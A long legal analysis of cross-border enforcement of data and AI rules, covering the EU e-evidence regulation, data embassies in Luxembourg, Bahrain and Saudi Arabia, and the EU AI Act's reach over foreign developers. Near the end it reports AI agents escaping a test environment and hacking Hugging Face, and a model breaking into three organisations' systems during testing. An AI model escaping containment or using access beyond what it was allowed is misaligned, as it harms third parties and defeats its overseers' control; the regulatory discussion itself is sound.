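Salgado wants Congress to treat cybersecurity as a national interest that partner states must respect, as they must already respect free speech. He also wants partner states to notify the US government when they send an order to an American company, and suggests giving the government a short period to object. He took this idea from the European Union.

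### Enforcement by the host state in the European Union

The EU's e-evidence regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, goes further than the CLOUD Act agreements because the host state's authorities must enforce a valid order. A companion directive requires companies that offer covered services in the EU to name an office or a legal representative there to receive orders. As under the CLOUD Act, orders apply regardless of where the data is stored.

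If a French judge wants messages from a company whose European office is in Dublin, the judge sends a production order directly to that office. The company normally has ten days to respond, or eight hours in an emergency. Because the order covers the contents of messages, the French authorities must also notify the Irish authorities, unless the crime took place in France and the suspect lives there. Ireland then has ten days to refuse, or 96 hours in an emergency.

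Ireland can refuse if Irish law protects the data through a legal privilege or press freedom, if the suspect has already been tried for the same offence, or if the order would clearly breach a fundamental right. It can also refuse if the conduct is not a crime in Ireland, unless it is on a list of serious offences, such as terrorism, that carry at least three years in prison.

If the company does not comply and has no acceptable excuse, France can ask Ireland to enforce the order. The Irish authorities have five working days to decide whether to do so, and they can fine the company. Member states must allow fines of up to 2% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. A company with no assets in France therefore still risks a fine if it has assets in Ireland.

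The member states could accept this because they already share a good deal of law, including a binding charter of fundamental rights, and the EU's Court of Justice can settle disagreements about what the regulation means. The United States and Britain have no common court and agreed not to take their disputes to any other court.

The regulation does not remove the American prohibition on disclosure. If the company in Dublin is American, it can object that the French order conflicts with American law, and a French court will decide whether to uphold the order. If the court upholds it, the company has to break one law or the other. Only an agreement with the United States can resolve this conflict, so the EU still needs one even though it now has its own enforcement system.

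### What AI rules would have to match

C's police could already get some AI data under an agreement like Britain's. Britain's covers any private company that lets the public communicate or process data by computer, which seems to include a company that runs a chatbot. If someone in C planned a bombing with a chatbot's help, the police could probably obtain the conversation. They could not obtain the model or the results of its safety tests, because these belong to the company and are not data it holds for a user. They also could not use the agreement to make the company change the model.

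Removing a legal bar would do little to help C's regulator. An American email company may be willing to answer a British warrant but barred from doing so by American law. An AI company in B can usually change its model or turn away users from C without breaking B's law, so if it refuses, it is usually by choice. C therefore needs B to compel the company, as Ireland would for France.

B and C would first need a shared standard for which breaches are serious enough to justify a request for data. Prison terms work as the standard for police requests because most countries punish murder and drug smuggling severely. Countries agree much less about AI, and conduct that brings a large fine in C may be lawful in B. A list of rules like Lessig's table would avoid this problem, but the two states would have to update it as the technology changed.

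Orders to change an AI model would also be harder to keep narrow in scope. A data order requires a company to copy one person's messages and doesn't change the service for anyone else. An order to retrain a model could change the answers that every user receives. Britain's first notice to Apple had a similar effect on people outside Britain, and the United States accepted 20,000 ordinary orders with far less objection than it raised to that notice. B would probably agree to enforce only orders that a company can carry out for C's users alone.

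Another difficulty is that the company is itself the target. In the smuggling case, the email company holds evidence about someone else, so Britain can promise not to target American corporations and still get what it wants. If C made the same promise to B, the agreement would apply only to foreign developers that use computers in B, such as the company from A. B might find that easier to accept, but A could reasonably complain that two other states were regulating its company without asking A.

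Finally, B would want grounds for refusal, probably including free speech, and time to consider them. Under the European regulation, the company preserves the data while the host state decides, which is inexpensive and harms nobody. There is often no equally harmless interim measure for an AI order. If the company in B has to suspend the model for ten days, its customers everywhere lose the service, but if the model stays available, people in C can keep getting dangerous instructions from it.

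## Data embassies in Luxembourg, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia

A data embassy is a set of servers in a host state that by agreement come under another state's law. Luxembourg and Bahrain have invited such arrangements, and Saudi Arabia has proposed to do the same. Britain and the United States, by contrast, spent years preparing before either let the other's police send orders to its companies. Host states offer data embassies mainly for commercial reasons, because a foreign government or company is more willing to rent servers abroad if its data stays under the law it already knows.

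### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia keeps most of its public records only in electronic form. In 2007 a wave of cyberattacks knocked out its banks, newspapers and government websites, and the government began looking for a place abroad to keep a working copy of its most important databases. It first considered its ordinary embassies, but they lacked the equipment to run servers securely, according to Mondaq's *Data Embassies*. Luxembourg's government owned data centres built to keep running through any unplanned fault. Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the “data embassy” concept* explains that Estonia had no data centres of that standard, and that Luxembourg was also willing to bar its own officials from the data. Estonia planned to store ten databases there, including those for the treasury, pensions, businesses and identity documents, according to GovInsider.

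Estonia and Luxembourg signed a treaty on 20 June 2017. The Luxembourg parliament's file, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi No 7185* (2017), contains the text and the government's explanatory memorandum. Luxembourg provides a dedicated space in a data centre, and Estonia pays rent. Luxembourg officials may enter only with the approval of Estonia's representative, which the treaty presumes in a fire or similar emergency. The police may not search the premises, and creditors may not seize anything in them. Estonia's servers are immune from every form of legal process, and everything stored on them counts as Estonian state archives. Luxembourg must protect the premises as well as it protects its own.

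Estonia is a tenant in the Luxembourg data centre, which is not Estonian territory. According to the memorandum, the data centre is not an embassy in law, and the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that protects real embassies, does not apply to it. Siim Sikkut, the Estonian government's chief information officer, was therefore wrong about territory when he told Euronews (2019) that under the agreement "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". The agreement also gives no immunity to any person. A Luxembourg court could try an Estonian technician for stealing a colleague's wallet in the server room, although the police would need Estonia's permission to enter and search for it.

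The claim about jurisdiction is closer to the truth, but no clause says that Estonian law governs the premises. Estonia hardly needs one, because it owns the servers and the data and can give orders to its own officials. International and EU law govern the treaty itself, supplemented where applicable by Luxembourg law. Luxembourg has only promised not to use its enforcement powers in one room, and its courts never have to enforce an Estonian order.

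If the two states cannot settle a dispute about the treaty themselves, three arbitrators decide it. Either state can end the agreement with 24 months' notice. Luxembourg may then hand the archives only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it cannot identify one, it must protect the archives like its own until a legal representative appears. The drafters seem to have been planning for a possible occupation of Estonia.

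Luxembourg receives rent, and the memorandum presents the agreement as part of a strategy to make the country a centre of digital trust in Europe. Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, and its site opened that July, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

### Bahrain's cloud law of 2018

Luxembourg made its promise to one government at a time, about that government's own records, while Bahrain made a general offer that includes private companies and does not depend on a treaty. Mogielnicki (2020) describes Bahrain as a small country with big digital ambitions, and better access to data as a way for it to stand out economically. The stated purpose of Bahrain's law, *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (Legislation & Legal Opinion Commission, 2018), is to encourage foreigners to use and invest in cloud services there.

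The customer can be any entity that exists under the law of a foreign state, such as a ministry or an AI developer, provided the Bahraini cabinet has designated both that state and the data centre. The law applies to the customer's "content", which includes software, text and images that the customer or its users transfer to the provider, as well as any computational results they derive from the service. A model that a foreign developer trained in Bahrain would probably count as the developer's content, since it is the result of a computation.

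Under Bahrain's decree, customer content is subject to the laws of the customer's home state and the exclusive jurisdiction of that state's courts and authorities. Suppose a bank from a designated state stores its records in Bahrain, and the bank's home regulator wants the cloud provider to preserve some of them. The regulator can send an order directly to the provider, which must give a copy of the order to Bahrain's Attorney General. If the provider does not obey, the regulator can ask for help in Bahrain. The competent judge and the Attorney General "shall" then order enforcement, as long as the foreign order is final and can no longer be appealed.

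This is enforcement on another state's behalf, which the data access agreement between the United States and Britain does not provide. Bahrain's decree also sets no minimum sentence, does not require the conduct to be an offence in Bahrain, and accepts orders from public authorities as well as courts. Ireland can refuse orders on grounds listed in the EU's e-evidence regulation, but Bahrain's decree lists none. Bahrain's cabinet can exclude a state whose orders it objects to, but the decree continues to apply to that state for another 120 days.

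A foreign authority can issue any valid order about the content, but Bahrain's judges must enforce only orders about accessing, disclosing or preserving the content, about its integrity, or about other matters on which Bahrain's cybercrime law already gives them power. They would clearly have to enforce an order to hand over a model's logs, but probably not an order to change the model's answers, unless the cybercrime law covers it.

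Unlike a member of Lessig's pact, Bahrain asks for no enforcement in return. It hopes to attract customers for its operators by enforcing against each customer a law they already have to obey. The offer would lose its appeal if Bahrain also enforced the laws of states where the customer's users live.

The decree therefore does little for C's regulator. If the company from A rents servers in Bahrain and the cabinet has designated A, the decree gives power over the model to A and none to C, where the users are. It may even weaken C's position, because a Bahraini judge who sympathised with C would have to respect A's exclusive jurisdiction over the content. The company also has some choice about whose law applies, since it could set up a subsidiary in a designated state with few AI rules and have the subsidiary sign the contract with the cloud provider. Under the decree, the cabinet can guard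 against this only by designating states carefully.

If a foreign company runs a messaging app from a designated data centre in Bahrain, its Bahraini users' messages are part of the company's content. Read literally, the law gives Bahraini courts no jurisdiction over those messages except to enforce the foreign state's orders.

### Saudi Arabia's three hubs

On 14 April 2025 Saudi Arabia's Communications, Space and Technology Commission published a draft Global AI Hub Law and asked for comments within a month. As O'Connell (2025) points out in *KSA*, the draft mentions AI only in its title. Elsewhere it refers to "advanced technologies", and its subject is data centres. It sets out three kinds of hub, each of which is a data centre in Saudi Arabia or a physically separate part of one. In its announcement, CST (2025), the commission offers private hubs to foreign countries, and extended and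 virtual hubs to large AI and cloud companies that want to host customers from around the world.

The table follows comparisons by three law firms: Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) and Al Tamimi's *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025).

| | Private hub | Extended hub | Virtual hub |
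|---|---|---|---|
| Who operates it | A foreign government | An approved private operator | An approved cloud provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
| Whose data it holds | That government's | The operator's or its subscribers' | The provider's customers' |
| Whose law applies | The foreign government's | The law of a foreign state that has made an agreement with Saudi Arabia | The law of the approved state where the customer is domiciled or incorporated |
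| What it requires | A treaty | A treaty and an agreement with the operator | Saudi approval, with no treaty necessary |
| What Saudi authorities do | Keep out, except in emergencies | The same, unless the parties agree otherwise | Help to enforce final foreign orders |

The private hub resembles the Luxembourg model but is more generous, because immunity could cover the foreign government's staff as well as its premises. In an extended hub, the foreign government must guarantee that a private company obeys the rules, and the company remains subject to Saudi law for what it does outside the hub. With either kind of hub, Saudi courts have no foreign order to enforce, because the foreign state deals with its own officials or with an operator that has accepted its law.

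A virtual hub is different because the provider is a Saudi company that may have no staff or money in the customer's home state. If it ignored a French court's order about a French customer's data, France might have no way to punish it. O'Connell writes that Saudi authorities will cooperate in enforcing final orders from the foreign state. These orders can require the provider to produce, disclose or preserve content. Of the three hubs, the virtual hub comes closest to enforcement on another state's behalf. But the law firms describe the duty differently. Meenagh, Koroleva and Imam (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies*, write only that Saudi courts "can" provide necessary assistance, which would leave a judge free to decline. Bahrain's law is firmer because it uses "shall".

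Saudi Arabia would also keep a power that Bahrain's decree does not mention. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes a clause that lets Saudi authorities "take action" if they reasonably consider that hosting or processing a customer's content could be "a harmful act against the Kingdom or any other state". Because the clause covers harm to other states, C could ask the Saudi authorities to step in if the company from A ran a model in a virtual hub and people used it to attack banks in C. C could ask even though A's courts had exclusive jurisdiction over the model, but the clause would leave the Saudis free to refuse.

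Nils Rauer, a German lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, thinks the law would let the EU's data and AI rules apply in a Saudi hub without a complex procedure. His view is plausible as to whose rules apply, but the orders O'Connell lists are about obtaining and keeping data. Neither O'Connell nor Pinsent Masons mentions any Saudi duty to collect a European fine.

Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft hub law. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as not in force and adds that it would not regulate AI systems. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists nine policies and consultations that Saudi regulators issued between March and July 2026, and the hub law is not among them.

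The commercial reasons for the draft law remain. Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope* calculated in 2025 that Riyadh's planned data centre capacity was barely 5% of London's forecast capacity. It also reported that analysts expected the law to help Saudi Arabia obtain restricted American chips.

Saudi Arabia also has competition from the United Arab Emirates. In January 2026, Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* reported that G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was asking foreign governments to keep their data in "digital embassies", on G42's infrastructure but under each government's own laws. G42 presents this as protection against natural disasters and cybercrime, and as a cheaper option for countries where land and energy cost more. A government that wanted assurance that the police would stay out of the facility, or that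 local courts would enforce a foreign order, would need it from the Emirati state, because a company cannot promise either.

### Whether the host's consent is enough

These hosts give the permission that the Lotus judgment requires. If a French regulator sends an order to a provider in Bahrain under the decree, France is not intruding, because a Bahraini statute makes the order binding there. Trachtman's view that a sovereign state may decide how to use its own powers fits data embassies especially well, because the host approached the foreigners and can decide what to ask in return.

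Consent is less of a problem here than it would be under Lessig's pact. Most of the people and companies under foreign law are foreign customers who chose to rent the servers and were already under that law at home. Bahraini users of a foreign app have a stronger complaint, since they chose neither the law nor the host of their data. Bahrain's consent to A's orders also waives only Bahrain's own objection, so C keeps its interest in a model that harms people in C.

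Saudi Arabia seems more willing to host other countries' data than to store its own abroad. Its data authority has proposed that businesses holding information about Saudi residents "shall store Personal Data within the Kingdom", according to the National Law Review's *Saudi Arabia Proposes Significant Data Protection Changes* (2026). The proposal would still permit transfers abroad, and it is unclear how much data would have to stay in the country. Still, such a requirement would make it awkward for the kingdom to tell other governments that their data is just as safe abroad as at home.

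The legal scholar Mando Rachovitsa defends the basic idea of a data embassy, in an argument outlined in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). Rachovitsa uses Estonia to show that a state can exercise sovereignty effectively abroad by combining a specially written treaty with suitable technology, whereas European writers on digital sovereignty tend to assume that it can do so only inside its own borders. Rachovitsa describes the treaty as giving the data centre diplomatic status. That is hard to reconcile with the Luxembourg government's memorandum, which grants protections similar to an embassy's but denies that the data centre is an embassy, even in diplomatic terms. According to Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept*, the digital diplomacy specialist Jovan Kurbalija would prefer a more exact term, such as "diplomatic enclave".

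Estonia is a favourable example for Rachovitsa because it owns its machines, may encrypt its communications however it likes, and has a host, Luxembourg, bound by the same EU law. An ordinary customer of a cloud company in Bahrain, by contrast, rents machines from a business that neither the customer nor its government controls.

Nighat (2026) argues in *Data embassies* that these arrangements make states look sovereign while leaving them dependent on others. Even Estonia relied on help from Microsoft, Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia, and Saudi Arabia's plans depend on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle. Nighat calls hosts such as Bahrain and Saudi Arabia "sovereignty-sellers". A data embassy in such a country depends on a treaty, the host's stability and the goodwill of private companies, and fails if any one of these fails. Nighat doubts that most poorer countries can follow Estonia, which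 spent decades building digital government before it needed to store a copy abroad.

Part of this criticism would apply wherever the servers stood, since a government that buys American chips for a data centre in its own capital depends on the same suppliers. The criticism is stronger when an American company also runs the servers. Suppose a German firm uses an American provider's data centre in Bahrain, and Bahrain's cabinet has designated Germany, giving it exclusive jurisdiction over the firm's data. An American prosecutor can still use the CLOUD Act to make the provider hand over the data, because Bahrain's law cannot take away America's power over an American company.

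The host can also end the arrangement. If Luxembourg did so, Estonia would have two years to move its data out. Under the Saudi draft, the cabinet could end any arrangement if diplomatic relations with the guest country ceased, or to protect "safety, national security, and sovereignty", as quoted in Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. A virtual hub would then keep its protection for 120 days, unless the notice allowed longer, and a private or extended hub would keep it for the period set by its treaty. Four months may be enough to copy an archive, but it is a short time for a company to find space, power and chips for a large computing cluster elsewhere. A guest in that position has reason to avoid offending its host, even while its own law nominally governs the servers.

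### The strikes of March 2026

In March 2026 drone strikes hit data centres in the Gulf belonging to Amazon Web Services, the American cloud company. Nighat reports that airports stopped working and the stock market closed. At a meeting on 10 March, the Saudi cabinet condemned Iran's attacks on the kingdom and its neighbours and named 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence, according to Argaam's *Saudi Cabinet names 2026 ‘Year of AI’* (2026).

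In a data embassy agreement, the host makes promises about its own police and courts, which do not prevent a drone attack. Luxembourg also promised physical protection, and its memorandum refers to NATO's security standards, but Bahrain's decree contains no similar duty. Rachovitsa considers whether diplomatic law and the law of war oblige other states to leave such a data centre alone. Even if they do, a legal claim against the attacker would be of little help to a government whose records have been destroyed.

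Estonia wanted a second copy of its records somewhere unlikely to be attacked at the same time as Tallinn. The strikes have made it harder for the Gulf states to present themselves as such a place, although a distant country might still accept the risk if it kept other copies elsewhere. For a regulator, the larger effect may be that companies move. Bahrain offers foreign authorities help only with content in its own designated data centres, so if a developer moves its model to a safer country, the authority must start again under that country's law.

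### Data protection and dangerous training runs

These arrangements began as a way to store records, but some promoters now want to use them for AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital embassies and AI sovereignty* argues that digital embassies could give governments access to computing power and AI infrastructure abroad, as well as a safe place for their data. The laws were written to protect customers' stored data from being read, seized or destroyed, and contain little to help a regulator who is worried about what a customer is building.

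Suppose the company from A starts training a model in Bahrain, and A's regulator concludes that the training run breaks A's safety rules. A is a designated state, so its regulator can order the provider to disclose the training records. A regulator often needs such evidence before it can do anything else. If the provider refuses, Bahrain's judges must help enforce the order, but only once it is final. The company can appeal in A, and a training run of a few months may finish before the appeals do.

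An order to stop the run has worse prospects, because the decree does not list stopping a computation among the things that judges must enforce. An order to preserve the content would protect the model. A's best course is to act against the company at home, which it could have done without Bahrain's help. If C is the state that fears the model, the decree gives C no means of acting against the company anywhere.

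A private hub could make enforcement harder. When a private company trains a dangerous model in an ordinary data centre, the host state can send inspectors or have the operator cut the power. If a foreign government trained such a model in a Saudi private hub, Saudi officials could enter only in an emergency, such as a fire, and Saudi Arabia would have promised to keep the hub supplied and connected. The foreign government would have to keep to peaceful uses and international law, but Saudi Arabia would have few ways to check that it did. Saudi Arabia could end the agreement on grounds of national security, but the hub would keep its immunity for the period set in the treaty, and the training could continue during that time.

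## The EU AI Act and models trained outside the Union

A regulator has less need of the host state's consent if it can decide what foreign companies may sell in its own market. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a developer can train a general-purpose model anywhere, but if it offers the model in the Union, it takes on duties that cover how the model was trained. The country where the chips are located has no say in this. The Act resembles the rule on safety tests that C could have entered in Lessig's table, except that the EU enforces its rule alone.

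### What brings a foreign developer under the Act

Under Article 2, the Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever the provider is based. This includes offering a free chatbot in the course of business. The provider is usually the company that developed the model and markets it under its own name. The Act applies if the company from A trains its model in B and sells access to it in France. If it trains the same model near Paris but sells it only in Brazil, the duties for general-purpose models do not seem to apply.

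The Act reaches further for AI systems, its term for the products that companies build with models. It covers a foreign provider whose system produces output that people use in the Union. For example, an Irish employer might send job applications to a firm in India, which ranks them with its own AI system and returns a shortlist. The Act would cover the Indian firm even if it had never sold the system in Europe. The duties for high-risk systems like this one will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

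A provider based outside the Union must appoint a representative in the Union before selling a general-purpose model there (Article 54). The representative checks that the provider has written the required technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can address the representative instead of the provider, which avoids the trouble Ofcom had in serving papers on 4chan. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. But the representative may be a small law firm that holds none of the provider's money, so a fine still has to be collected from the provider.

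Every provider must document how it built and tested the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* notes that providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

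### Getty Images v Stability AI

A copyright case shows why a legislature might want a rule that applies regardless of where training happens. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, in the English High Court, alleging that it had copied millions of Getty's photographs to train Stable Diffusion, an image generator. English copyright law covers copying done in the United Kingdom, but the training had run on rented Amazon machines in the United States. During the trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that any of the training took place in the UK. Getty has a separate lawsuit in California.

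Getty kept a second claim, which depended on what Stability had brought into the UK. English law forbids importing or dealing in an "infringing copy", and an article made abroad counts as infringing if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The rule works well against pirated books, because a seller gains nothing by printing them abroad. Getty argued that it also applied to an AI model.

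In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" could be intangible, such as a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). But she held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it neither stored the photographs nor reproduced them. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over early versions of the model that had generated images with Getty's watermarks. In December the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

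A week after the judgment, a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models did contain copies of German song lyrics they had memorised. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the German court had evidence that the model could reproduce the lyrics from simple prompts. A copy inside a model is present wherever the model is used, so the copyright owner can sue in a country where it is in use without proving where the training took place. A developer whose model contains no copy can avoid English liability for the training by renting machines abroad.

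### Copyright duties for training abroad

EU law allows people to copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the copyright owner has expressly reserved that use, for instance with a notice that a web crawler can read. Copying a reserved work for this purpose requires permission. The AI Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for finding and respecting these reservations, as the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains.

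Recital 106 extends this duty to every provider that places a model on the Union market, wherever the copying for its training took place. Its stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in Europe by following lower copyright standards elsewhere. Without the recital, a French developer that left out reserved works would compete in Paris against an American one that had used them.

The recital is legally weak because it is part of the statute's preamble, which can guide the reading of an article but cannot create a duty that the articles lack. Article 53 requires a policy to comply with EU copyright law, but that law does not generally govern copying done in Virginia. A developer could therefore argue that its policy need not cover training in the United States. The best answer is that this reading would defeat the article's purpose, since many of the models sold in Europe are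 trained elsewhere. In practice, the Commission supports the broader reading, which covers training abroad, by supervising every provider's copyright policy, including those of companies that have not signed its voluntary code.

Even on the broad reading, the Act gives a photographer no right to damages when a company copies their reserved pictures in Virginia. The AI Office can fine the company for its poor policy, but the money goes to the EU. The photographer still has to sue in the United States, where the law may be less favourable. In June 2025, for example, a federal judge in San Francisco held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use.

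In a resolution adopted in March 2026, the European Parliament called the existing rules insufficient and asked for EU copyright law to cover every generative model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. The Commission replied in July that it was reviewing the copyright directive, but did not commit to a position on training abroad. Britain considered a similar rule. In January 2025 the House of Lords voted to make developers with links to the UK comply with British copyright law wherever they trained their models, but the government had the clause removed in the House of Commons.

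Opponents of such rules can point to the bookseller's problem from the debate between Goldsmith and Post. A company can remove an item from its website in one country, but it can't remove a photograph from a trained model for Europeans only. It has to train without the photograph for everyone, train a second model for Europe, or stay out of the European market. If thirty countries applied their own copyright law to the same training run, the developer would have to satisfy the strictest law on every point. Supporters can reply that Europe is only setting a condition of sale, as it does for imported toys. But a condition on how a company made a product interferes more with the country of manufacture than a condition on the product itself.

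### The AI Office's powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can require a provider to hand over documents and other information (Article 91). If this information is not enough, or if the Office suspects systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through the provider's ordinary interface or with deeper access, including to source code (Article 92). The Commission can then require the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

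A provider that breaks the rules, ignores a formal request or refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion can be fined up to €300 million.

The value of the European market probably affects a developer's decision to comply more than the maximum fine does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the €10 billion company makes a profit of €500 million a year in the Union. It will accept quite expensive duties to protect that income. If it makes only €10 million there, it will leave as soon as the duties cost more than that. After leaving, it may have nothing in Europe for the Commission to seize, and its home courts would probably treat a fine as they would treat Ofcom's. A small country can pass the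 same law as the EU, but few large developers would change a training run to keep customers there, so it has more to gain from a reciprocal arrangement.

Enforcement of the EU's other digital laws suggests that the threat works on companies with a large European business. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under its competition rules for large platforms. By mid-September the company had stopped favouring its own services in its search results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Clearview, which has no European sales to lose, has not paid any of its fine in Italy.

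### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents foreign providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that cannot be right, because Euractiv published an interview on 26 August, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, discussed the requests.

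On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had written to more than 30 companies but did not name them, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports that they were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen later said that about ten developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety and about twenty companies questions about copyright. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese firms were among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

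The Commission asked the first group how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, including how they protect the buildings and machines that hold it. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent the copyright questions to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request receives a second one and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

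An American developer has to tell the EU's AI Office how it secures a data centre in Texas, and no American official has to approve the request. British police, by contrast, needed years of negotiation before they could send an order directly to an American email company. The AI Office could act at once because American law generally does not forbid a developer from describing its own security.

Checking the answers is harder. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, three policy groups and several researchers pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as how much compute a developer has used. The Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself, etailment reports, but a test of a finished model reveals little about the machines that trained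 it. The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its work, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's security incidents. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. One of Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, after a testing partner mistakenly left it connected to the internet. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk writes that it also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

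The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies. It had not yet fined anyone under these powers.

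### Models that nobody in Europe can buy

The incidents happened during testing, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped agent as one the company had put into service. A Commission official replied that the EU would not police testing itself but could act once an escaped model affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews story that reported both remarks.

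The Commission has also taken the wider position that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement, as it told Soares for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026). But The New Indian Express reports that four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, say the rules do not cover research, testing or development.

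The Commission has a good case if the company later sells the model in Europe. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may arise from a model's development, and that requirement would make little sense if the AI Office could never ask what happened during development. The case is much weaker if the company never sells the model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and it is hard to describe a model's escape as supplying a product.

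Under the effects principle in international law, the EU could make rules for foreign tests that harm computers in Europe. The limit comes from the Act itself, which uses sale as its main trigger. The EU's legislature could add another trigger without asking any other state. The host state's help would matter only if the Commission wanted a test stopped while it was running.

A developer might also finish a powerful model and keep it for its own staff, perhaps to write software or design the next model. Recital 97 would free a company from the duties for purely internal uses that affect nobody's rights and are not essential to a product for others, but it also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission can rely on that sentence, but, as with recital 106, Article 2 still requires a model on the Union market. If the developer sells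 other models in Europe, the Commission can at least threaten those sales. It could also ask about the internal model while investigating how the company manages risk in the products it sells.

The Act does not reach a developer with no European sales. Such a developer might work only for its own government, or block European visitors as several sites fined by Ofcom have blocked British ones. That outcome is acceptable for a consumer protection rule, since Europeans are no longer using the model, but not for a rule about dangerous capabilities, because someone outside Europe can still use the model to attack a European hospital. Refusing market access then deprives European customers of a product without making the hospital safer.

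### Openly released weights

Anyone can download a model's published weights and run the model on their own machines. The Act treats publishing the weights as a way of placing the model on the market. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that open models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, but that the duties on copyright and training summaries always apply. Foreign developers of open models without systemic risk also don't need a representative in the EU, so the AI Office may have no one there to contact.

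The power to withdraw or recall a model is of limited use once its weights have been published. A company that serves a model only from its own computers can switch it off for Europe in a day. If it has published the weights, it can take down the official copy but can't delete the copies that people have already made. The Commission could still press European businesses that host the files or build products with them, because they remain within its reach even when the developer does not.

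Some developers use their licences to keep out of the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, gives no rights in its multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) to people living in the EU or companies based there. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the Union, a company that builds the model into a product for Europe becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties, which it may be unable to perform. A small German software firm, for example, cannot document training that Meta carried out in America, so the only safe option is to use a different model.

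### The American objection and the Commission's reply

A company's home state can retaliate against the EU for regulating the company. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tension. In August 2025, during a dispute over other digital rules and taxes, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports for countries whose measures discriminated against American technology. The Commission answered that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory.

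The American complaint is that the EU singles out American companies and that regulation slows innovation. The evidence for the first objection is thin, since the Act applies the same duties to everyone and the first requests also went to European and Chinese firms. Investigations will still fall mainly on American companies, because they lead the market and their models were involved in the summer's best-known incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), Virkkunen responded to the second objection in October 2026 by saying that well-designed rules build the trust innovation depends on, and that the EU would keep enforcing its own rules while it sought an international agreement.

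Neither reply removes the threat. A tariff on European cars would hurt an industry that has nothing to do with AI, and member states that export a lot to the United States might then urge the Commission to be lenient with a developer. An American blocking law could also forbid developers to answer the AI Office.

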